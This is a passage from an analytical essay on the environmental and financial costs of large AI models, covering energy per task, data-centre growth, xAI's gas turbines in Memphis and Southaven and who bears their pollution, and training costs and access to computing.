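| Vision Perceiver | Classifying pictures | 2.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Writing text | 19 |
| Mitsua Diffusion One | Generating pictures | 187 |
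| Stable Diffusion XL | Generating pictures | 1,640 |
| Llama 3 70B | Writing text | 1,720 |

Generating one picture with Stable Diffusion XL thus takes as much energy as generating one text answer with a large model, and over 600 times as much as classifying a picture with the less efficient of the two classifiers. The test handles one request at a time, which is inefficient, so commercial services may use considerably less energy with the same models.

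People make 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's models. If each took as much energy as one from Stable Diffusion XL, the total would be about 0.26 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, enough electricity for a small town, though OpenAI's real figure could be much higher or lower. The environmental objection to scale is therefore fairly weak for an image classifier or a model like the original CLIP, but stronger for image generators and for chatbots that join an image encoder to a large language model.

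### Machine-written and human-written pages

People often respond to worries about AI's footprint by arguing that humans emit more than machines when they do the same work. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that a model running on low-carbon electricity can emit about a hundredth as much carbon as a human when writing a document.

A ratio like this is easy to get by counting all of a person's emissions while they write. The average person emits 5 tonnes a year, or 570 grams an hour. If a page takes an hour to write, that is 500 times the 1.14 grams that Mistral's model emits. But most of the 570 grams comes from things like heating, food and travel, which the writer still needs if a machine writes the page.

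A fairer comparison counts only the emissions that change when the writer uses the model. If the writer's laptop draws 30 watts, an hour of writing uses 30 Wh, which emits about 10 grams on the Texas grid. If the writer instead spends ten minutes prompting the model and checking its answer, then switches the laptop off, the laptop and model together emit about 2.8 grams. This is still lower, but by a factor of less than four. If the writer keeps working on the laptop for the rest of the hour, using the model adds 1.14 grams to the laptop's 10.

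The advantage also disappears if people produce many more pages because AI makes text easier to write. The claim can therefore be true of a page that somebody had to write anyway, but it is a poor argument that AI reduces emissions overall.

### Use, training and total demand

By 2021 some companies already seemed to use more energy running models than training them, as Bender and colleagues had thought they might. Patterson and colleagues cited estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing was for running models. But Luccioni and colleagues note in their BLOOM study that Meta attributed only about a third of its machine-learning carbon footprint to running them.

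How soon a model's use consumes more electricity than its training depends on how popular the model is. Pretraining Meta's Llama 4 Scout took 3,500 MWh, enough for 14.6 billion prompts at Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt. A service with a billion prompts a day would use that much in about two weeks. BLOOM's test service, which received 558 requests an hour, would have taken more than 20 years to use as much electricity as the model's final training.

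Spending more energy on training a popular model can reduce its total energy use if the model then takes less energy to run. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which 10% of the energy goes to training and 90% to use. Doubling the training energy while cutting the energy for use by 20% would lower the total from 100 units to 92, with 20 for training and 72 for use.

Efficiency gains have not stopped data centres' total energy demand from growing. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in this demand had not happened, citing research that found a rise of only 6% since 2010 despite 550% more computing capacity, but their conclusion is now out of date. Enlit World reported in April 2026, citing the International Energy Agency, that data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*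 (November 2026) reports that the agency expects them to use 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That would be growth of roughly 16% a year.

This growth is compatible with a fall in energy per prompt because total energy is the number of prompts multiplied by the average energy of each. If the average falls by half and people send four times as many prompts, the total doubles. Greater efficiency may encourage more use, and developers can use the energy saved for longer reasoning or for agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task. Google's 33-fold improvement for a typical text prompt is therefore not evidence that its total energy use fell.

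The totals cover all data centres, which also handle video, banking and ordinary web pages. Generating 485 TWh at the carbon intensity of the Texas data centre would emit about 160 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or around half a percent of the world's emissions. This is significant, though a small share of the total, and AI caused only part of it. A global figure also does not show local air pollution or differences in who lives near the power stations.

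Public data do not show how much of this total each model accounts for. *Misinformation by Omission* reports that direct disclosure of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of notable new models. In May 2025, models with no usable environmental data handled 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Google's study covers only the use of Gemini, not its development. The most complete recent account of building a language model is still the one for Olmo 3, a research institute's family of models with at most 32 billion parameters.

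## Who bears the environmental costs

The Maldives example in "Stochastic Parrots" rests on the premise that the environmental costs of large models fall on people who gain little from them. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and does the same harm wherever a data centre emits it, so climate damage falls mainly on the people most vulnerable to it. Who is affected by air pollution, noise, water shortages and higher electricity bills depends much more on where companies build data centres.

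### Climate damage

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2023 synthesis report supports the premise for climate change in general. It found that death rates from floods, droughts and storms between 2010 and 2020 were 15 times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in the least vulnerable ones, and that the most vulnerable communities had contributed least to warming.

AI's share of this harm is small, since all data centres, including those that do no AI work, cause only about half a percent of emissions. Flying and steelmaking are unfair in the same way, so this unfairness is a weak reason to single out AI unless its emissions grow much faster than those from other sources.

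### Boxtown and the first Memphis data centre

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre called Colossus in a former Electrolux factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. A few miles away is Boxtown, a predominantly Black neighbourhood with a median income of $37,000, according to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*. Freed slaves lived there after the Civil War, and heavy industry moved in during the twentieth century. A 2013 study put the cancer rate in south-west Memphis at four times the national average.

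The local utility could at first supply only 50 megawatts, a third of what xAI wanted. The company brought in 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. They could emit an estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Mayor Paul Young said in April 2025 that only 15 turbines were in use, but environmentalists' thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

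xAI had no air permits for these turbines. The county health department considered them temporary and exempt, and in July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 permanent ones. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed with another group, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, as the Tri-State Defender reported. By then xAI had removed the temporary turbines.

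Studies of the air around this first site found modest effects. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite data from before and after June 2024 and found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3%. Peak levels had risen by 79% right around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, but peaks can depend on a few unusual hours. The researchers also noted that a nearby power plant was running more.

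In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis calculated how exhaust from xAI's data center would spread. They found that it would raise fine-particle levels, which already exceeded the national limit, by about 1%. Satellite data showed no significant change in these particles. However, their calculation relied on xAI's own emissions figures, and their satellite comparison did not cover nitrogen dioxide.

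The City of Memphis commissioned air tests on two days in June 2025 and declared the air safe. The tests covered three locations and did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The city's *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025) also records southerly winds on the second day, which would have carried exhaust from xAI's data centre north rather than east towards Boxtown. Community groups later installed sensors, which found regular breaches of federal health standards in South Memphis, according to News From The States. But the area also has a refinery, factories and other power plants, so those readings do not show how much xAI contributed.

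### The turbines in Southaven

The evidence is much stronger for xAI's larger second data centre, Colossus 2. It is in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, but its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that turbines on trailers needed no permit if each stayed for less than 12 months. A year later there were 69, with a total capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction, which removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust and which the county permit for the first Memphis site requires.

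*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometres away. From April to July 2026, the difference grew by an amount equal to 49% of the area's average level in the same months of the previous two years. Relative to normal variation, this was the largest increase at any of 656 urban locations in the United States since 2020. The increase grew as turbines arrived, and it extended downwind. Two older power plants nearby would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to explain it.

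About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increases, two thirds of them in Tennessee:

| | Pollution hotspot | Shelby County, Tennessee | DeSoto County, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 76% | 52% | 33% |
| Residents below the poverty line | 27% | 18% | 10% |

The added nitrogen dioxide therefore reaches people who are poorer and more often Black than the residents of either surrounding county. Satellites measure the gas in a whole column of air, so their readings cannot show whether the air at ground level exceeds the legal limit. The nearest official monitor that was recently active is 25 kilometres away.

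Nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles over hours as they travel. Qiang and colleagues estimate that these particles cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. The estimate rises to 8.5 deaths with a more recent study of how particles affect mortality. Half of the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres away, and 82% are outside Mississippi, so the hotspot's demographics are a poor guide to who dies. But the estimate leaves out the effects of breathing nitrogen dioxide itself, including childhood asthma, which would fall more heavily on people living nearby.

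The death toll also depends on how much the turbines emit, which is uncertain. Qiang and colleagues calculated that they emit 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, based on the types of turbine and their operating times. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimated 870 kilograms an hour from satellite images of the plume. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate would mean about 18 deaths a year.

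The higher figure is hard to reconcile with measurements from exhaust stacks. It would imply 0.93 kilograms per megawatt-hour even if every turbine without SCR had run at full power all the time, while tests on two turbines of a common type in the fleet found less than 0.4. However, when Gauld and colleagues checked their method against seven power plants with continuous monitors, its estimates were too low until they corrected for this. Continuous monitoring at Southaven would settle the question, but Mississippi does not require it for the temporary turbines.

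Buying electricity from the grid would not clearly have reduced the total harm. Per megawatt-hour, the turbines do 3.6 times as much damage through nitrogen oxides as grid power. When sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the two do about the same damage in the main model, because the grid still burns some coal. Generating power on site therefore mostly changed who is exposed to the pollution.

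SCR would have reduced the harm more reliably. Fitting it to the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. On a new turbine used for 30 years, it would avoid damage worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost. But if Mississippi counted only the damage within its own borders, the benefit would be less than a third of the cost. A regulator that considers only one state, or only a turbine's short stay at a site, therefore has little financial reason to require equipment that would protect people in Tennessee.

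### The lawsuit, and the case for the project

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over 27 turbines that it says the company installed in Southaven without permits. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replied that the turbines were mobile and exempt, and that the law allowing citizens to bring such suits was unconstitutional. The Justice Department sided with the company, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten national security, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

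On 19 October, the court refused the department's request to end the case. By 24 October, the department had filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the suit and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling undermines xAI's main defence, but the court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

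The turbines are due to leave under an agreement between xAI and Mississippi. Rozier (2026) reported in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that the agreement let some stay up to five months past their original deadlines. The state amended the agreement in September, and most of the units without SCR now have deadlines between March and July 2027. Permission for the cleaner ones expires at the end of 2026, so the turbines still allowed in January 2027 will emit about 16% more nitrogen oxides per unit of capacity than those allowed in December 2026.

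xAI also has a permit for 41 permanent turbines with SCR, which the NAACP has appealed. A study commissioned by the NAACP's lawyers estimates that these would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). That is surprisingly close to the estimate for the much dirtier temporary fleet, partly because it counts more kinds of pollution and illness.

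Southaven residents also complain of noise. Gaffney describes a constant drone in a mixed-income neighbourhood, despite a $7 million sound wall. One family there says its children cannot sleep and doubts it could afford to move. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that residents have proposed a class action over the noise and its effect on home values.

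According to the Memphis Flyer, xAI says its monitoring shows that air quality meets federal standards. Its supporters in Memphis also cite the tax revenue. xAI did not ask for a property tax discount on its first site, which officials expected to bring in at least $25 million a year in property taxes. Mayor Young proposed spending a quarter of xAI's property taxes, about $6 million a year from that site, within five miles of its data centres. The company also began building an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, which would let it and two other large users draw less from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. The director of a local group that protects the aquifer welcomed the plant but worried about who would run it if xAI left.

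These are substantial benefits for a city that has struggled to attract business. But TIME also reports that xAI had become the biggest investor in the chamber of commerce, which was the project's most vocal defender. Residents had also seen earlier promises fail, according to TIME. Electrolux received $188 million in subsidies for the same site and announced the site's closure six years later. State representative Justin Pearson, whose district includes Boxtown, argues that residents should not have to accept pollution to get their potholes filled. xAI could benefit Memphis as a whole and still harm the people who live nearest to the turbines.

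### Beyond Memphis

Southaven's rank among the 656 locations makes it an extreme case, but it may not remain one. US gas-fired capacity in development to directly power data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts, though developers may never build much of it. Qiang and colleagues modelled a similar fleet at several other planned sites and found that at most about half of the damage would stay within the host state. This suggests that people outside the host state will often bear much of the damage, whatever their race or income.

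Most data centres use grid electricity, so their air pollution comes from power stations that may be far away. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that US data centres could cause more than $20 billion in health damage a year by 2030, at the upper end of its range, and that households in some disadvantaged communities could bear 200 times the burden of households in less affected places. This is a model projection, and because the ratio compares extremes, it does not show how much more poor households bear on average.

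Many data centres are in rich areas. The world's largest cluster is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the wealthiest counties in the United States, where data centres pay a large share of local taxes. According to the Central Statistics Office in Ireland, a rich country, data centres used 21% of the country's metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban homes combined.

Data centres can also impose costs on poor people more generally, by raising electricity bills. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that growth in electricity demand, mostly from data centres, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs by 2040. An extra $37 a month is about 1.5% of a $30,000 annual income but 0.3% of a $150,000 one. Regulators can prevent some of this increase by charging data centres for the power stations and lines they require.

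Water use matters most where water is already short. Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two thirds of the US data centres built or planned since 2022 were in areas of high water stress, but these areas include both wealthy suburbs and poor towns. In 2024, a Chilean court partly reversed the approval of a Google data centre in Santiago because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google then said it would redesign the project to use air cooling. Residents can therefore sometimes prevent such a burden if the law lets them challenge a project before it is built.

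The other half of the premise, that those who bear the environmental harm benefit least, is harder to test. A student in Lagos can use a cheap model that works fairly well in Yoruba, while some of the pollution from running it affects Americans. People in Boxtown can use the same chatbots as everyone else, but that access does little to compensate someone with asthma. Speakers of Dhivehi fit the original argument better, since models still cost more per sentence in their language and sea-level rise threatens their country.

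The evidence therefore supports the premise well for nitrogen dioxide exposure around Southaven, but only weakly for Boxtown. The premise also holds for climate damage, though AI contributes little to it. For data centres in general, the evidence shows that many of the costs fall on people who had no say in the decision to build, but not that these people are consistently poor, Black or badly served by AI.

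## Financial costs and who can afford to build models

The cost of training can deny people a say in the models. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that high costs limit who can do research and which languages and groups benefit from it. They noted that more than 90% of the world's languages, used by over a billion people, had little or no support from language technology. They also pointed out that a voice assistant like Alexa helps only people who can afford one and who speak a language variety it can handle.

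"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites a search for a better model design as an example of poor value. Strubell's team estimated that the search cost about $150,000 and improved translation from English to German by 0.1 BLEU points. Few university groups could justify spending that much on so small a gain. The largest training runs now cost thousands of times as much.

### What goes into a cost estimate

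The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They studied 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it came out.

A developer can reuse its chips, so the estimate counts only the value they lose during the run. If $V$ is the value of one chip at the start, including its share of the servers and network, and $H$ is the number of chip-hours, the hardware cost is roughly

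$$C=V\times\frac{H}{8760}\times 0.32$$

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value as newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues then add the cost of electricity.

This method gives a low cost for CLIP. Training its largest transformer version on 256 chips took 73,728 chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the equipment was worth $20,000, which is roughly what the study's figures suggest for that generation, the run used up about $54,000 of hardware value. Electricity would have added a few thousand dollars. Buying the hardware would have cost $5.1 million, but a group without chips could have rented them. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave estimates about twice as high on average, which would put the run at something like $110,000. A well-funded university group could afford that, which helps explain why others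 could train open versions of CLIP once LAION had supplied the data.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was far more expensive:

| What the estimate counts | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware's lost value and electricity, final run only | $40 million |
| Hardware's lost value, including experiments | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The last figure is a better guide to who can enter the field than the first, which is the most common in public debate. A company that already owns the chips, or can borrow money to buy them, pays much less per model than a newcomer.

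None of these figures includes staff costs. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT, pay and company shares for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the estimated total development cost. Energy made up only 2% to 6%, so using less electricity would reduce pollution but barely make models more affordable to develop. The estimates exclude the costs of data-centre buildings and of acquiring training data.

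Estimates of training costs may allow too little for experiments and failed runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final training run. For the open model family Olmo 3, it took more than five times as much.

### Costs in 2026

Cottier and colleagues projected that a single training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. It is hard to tell whether one already has. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the highest estimates in Epoch AI's database and finds that the cost of the most expensive run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. It about doubled each year, which is slower than the earlier trend.

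According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, however, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other figures, since the computation used for training grows fivefold a year while chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year. If costs had risen 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would have reached about $2.6 billion by July 2026.

The most likely reason for the conflict is missing data. The database has cost estimates for only some models, and companies publish little about their newest ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on one training run that year. Such a run may have taken place without the developer publishing enough information to estimate its cost.

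Company accounts are firmer evidence, and they show that competing costs far more than one final training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of that going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

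Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). This planned spending depends on revenue the company has yet to earn. But even a newcomer with a better idea would struggle to raise a hundredth of that amount.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power in late 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All five belong to American companies. OpenAI's data centres had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI calculated this from OpenAI's figures for electric power.

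The Allen Institute for AI, which is much better equipped than most universities, used 1.12 million GPU-hours for the final training of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. If those GPUs were about as fast as H100s, OpenAI's chips together could do the same work in 40 minutes.

The gap between China and the United States is also wide. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Two sites can't represent each country's total capacity, but revenue is similarly uneven. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

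Most countries could not afford to build a leading model from scratch. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, several times the annual GDP of the Maldives. The Maldives could not plausibly afford to build such a model for Dhivehi.

Public computing is one response to these costs. "Stochastic Parrots" (2021) repeated a recommendation by Strubell's team that governments invest in shared computing for researchers. BLOOM's makers used a French public supercomputer to train the model on data they chose in 46 human languages. This gave people outside the big companies control over pretraining, which "Stochastic Parrots" had said they lacked.

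The computation used for the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). A government that buys a large computer once will soon find it small by industry standards. The computer will still be useful for medium-sized models, where the choice of languages may matter more than matching the leading models on difficult mathematics.

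Institutions also face barriers other than cost. African institutions were already almost absent from the main language-technology conferences in 2018, before the most expensive models existed, so cheaper chips alone would not have corrected their absence.

### Falling prices

Using a model has become much cheaper, though building the best ones has become more expensive. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average.

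On a test with PhD-level science questions, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 at a cost of about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 40 cents per thousand. This drop of more than 700-fold is unusually steep, since the average rate would produce a drop of about 47-fold in that time.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. People who can't afford the newest models therefore mostly have to wait, often only briefly.

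*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower but still very fast fall in the price of a given level of ability, five- to tenfold a year. It also attributes much of the progress on benchmarks to models that cost more to run, so the best available answers can stay expensive despite this fall.

Investors' money might also be keeping prices artificially low, as a reader objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17 billion. But according to Downing, Claude's revenue covers the cost of serving customers. At least for Anthropic, the losses come mainly from other spending, so they are weak evidence that it sells Claude's answers for less than they cost to produce.

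A more important limitation for under-represented groups is that the price series doesn't cover any of their languages. Anthropic's cheap Haiku 5.5 still does clearly worse in Yoruba than in English, while the expensive Fable 5.2 does not. So a cheap model that matches last year's best model on science questions in English may not match it for a Yoruba speaker, who may also pay for more tokens per sentence.

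### Free models, and what they leave fixed

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, from Mistral in France and from Amazon. The best of these open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, though the lag may differ for other abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models briefly closed in 2024 but reopened in 2025.

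In a 2025 review, Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. It described models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, which overstates access because many of those people do not own a computer with a powerful graphics card. A school or a clinic might be able to buy one.

The same review reports that DeepSeek's V3 used a tenth of the computation of Meta's Llama 3. Developers with fewer chips can therefore produce competitive models, which weakens the claim that only those with the largest budgets can. But DeepSeek is a well-funded company, so its success is weak evidence that a university in Dakar could do the same.

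Adapting a finished model costs far less than pretraining one. Turning Olmo 3's larger base model into an ordinary chat model took less than half a percent of the electricity used to train the base. A team with a modest grant can do this work, and many do. Uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have tripled since 2023, according to Stanford HAI, although US-based projects still attract the most attention.

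Adaptation works best when the problem is that a model has seen too few examples. For example, retraining the last layer of an image classifier on household photographs cut its accuracy gap between regions by two thirds. Adaptation works less well on associations that pretraining has spread throughout a model, as the mixed results of the repairs to CLIP suggest. Teams that adapt a model usually cannot inspect its original training data, because most companies that release weights keep that data secret.

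Free weights remove much of the cost of using and modifying models, but the original developer still decides which web pages to collect, whom the filters exclude and how much emphasis to give Yoruba. The developer can also stop releasing its models. A community that has built tools on one could keep using the old version but would have no right to the next.

### A dataset for $67,000

GeoDE, the collection of photographs of common objects from six world regions, shows that a small research team can gather images from regions that web data covers poorly. Its nearly 62,000 pictures cost about $67,000, less than half the price of the 2019 design search, though this presumably excludes the researchers' own salaries.

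The team used this money to get new photographs with known regions and reliable labels, which other researchers have since used to test models. Buying a similar dataset for each of a hundred neglected subjects would cost a company $6.7 million, which is small compared with the cost of training GPT-4.

Paid collection is too expensive for pretraining. At GeoDE's price of $1.08 per picture, a dataset as large as the one OpenAI used for CLIP (400 million pictures) would cost $432 million, about 8,000 times the estimated hardware cost of training CLIP. Web data is popular because it is almost free, and a team that wants to choose every picture has to accept a much smaller dataset. Paid collection is better suited to testing models and filling particular gaps than to replacing web data.

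### What the money might have done instead

Bender and colleagues also worried about opportunity cost, or what people give up by spending time and money on larger models. They wanted the field to put more effort into approaches that need less data, and mentioned Masakhane, the African translation network, as a promising example.

Building larger models takes money from such work only if that money would otherwise have funded it. Investors put billions into data centres because they expect a return, and few would have paid for a Dhivehi text collection instead. Public research grants and skilled people's time are easier to redirect. OpenAI listed 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, while Google listed 941 for Gemini. Cottier and colleagues assume that a full-time researcher or engineer typically costs $330,000 a year, enough to pay for almost five datasets the size of GeoDE. Some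 of these contributors would probably have done other useful research, but nobody can say how many would have chosen neglected languages.

The main reply is that large general models have delivered tools that the alternatives had not. Blind people now get much better descriptions of their photographs, and the best chatbots do well on exam questions in Yoruba.

"Stochastic Parrots" itself contains early evidence for this reply. In a study it describes, a system that used ELMo, a pretrained language model from 2018, needed only 1% of the labelled examples to match a system trained on 10% without pretraining. The task was in English, but the saving should matter most where labelled examples are scarce. Expensive pretraining can therefore make small projects cheaper, so in this respect the two approaches support each other.

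This is a strong answer to the claim that the money was wasted, but it does not justify every further increase in size. In Google's experiment with 100 billion image-text pairs, the last tenfold increase in data barely improved results on photographs from the poorest homes. Giving rare languages more weight improved results in those languages without new data.

Developers can build large models and also pay for better data on neglected groups. One percent of Anthropic's computing spending in a single quarter of 2026 was nearly $100 million, enough for about 1,500 datasets like GeoDE. At that price, whether a leading company pays for better data on poor households or small languages depends much more on its priorities than on its budget.
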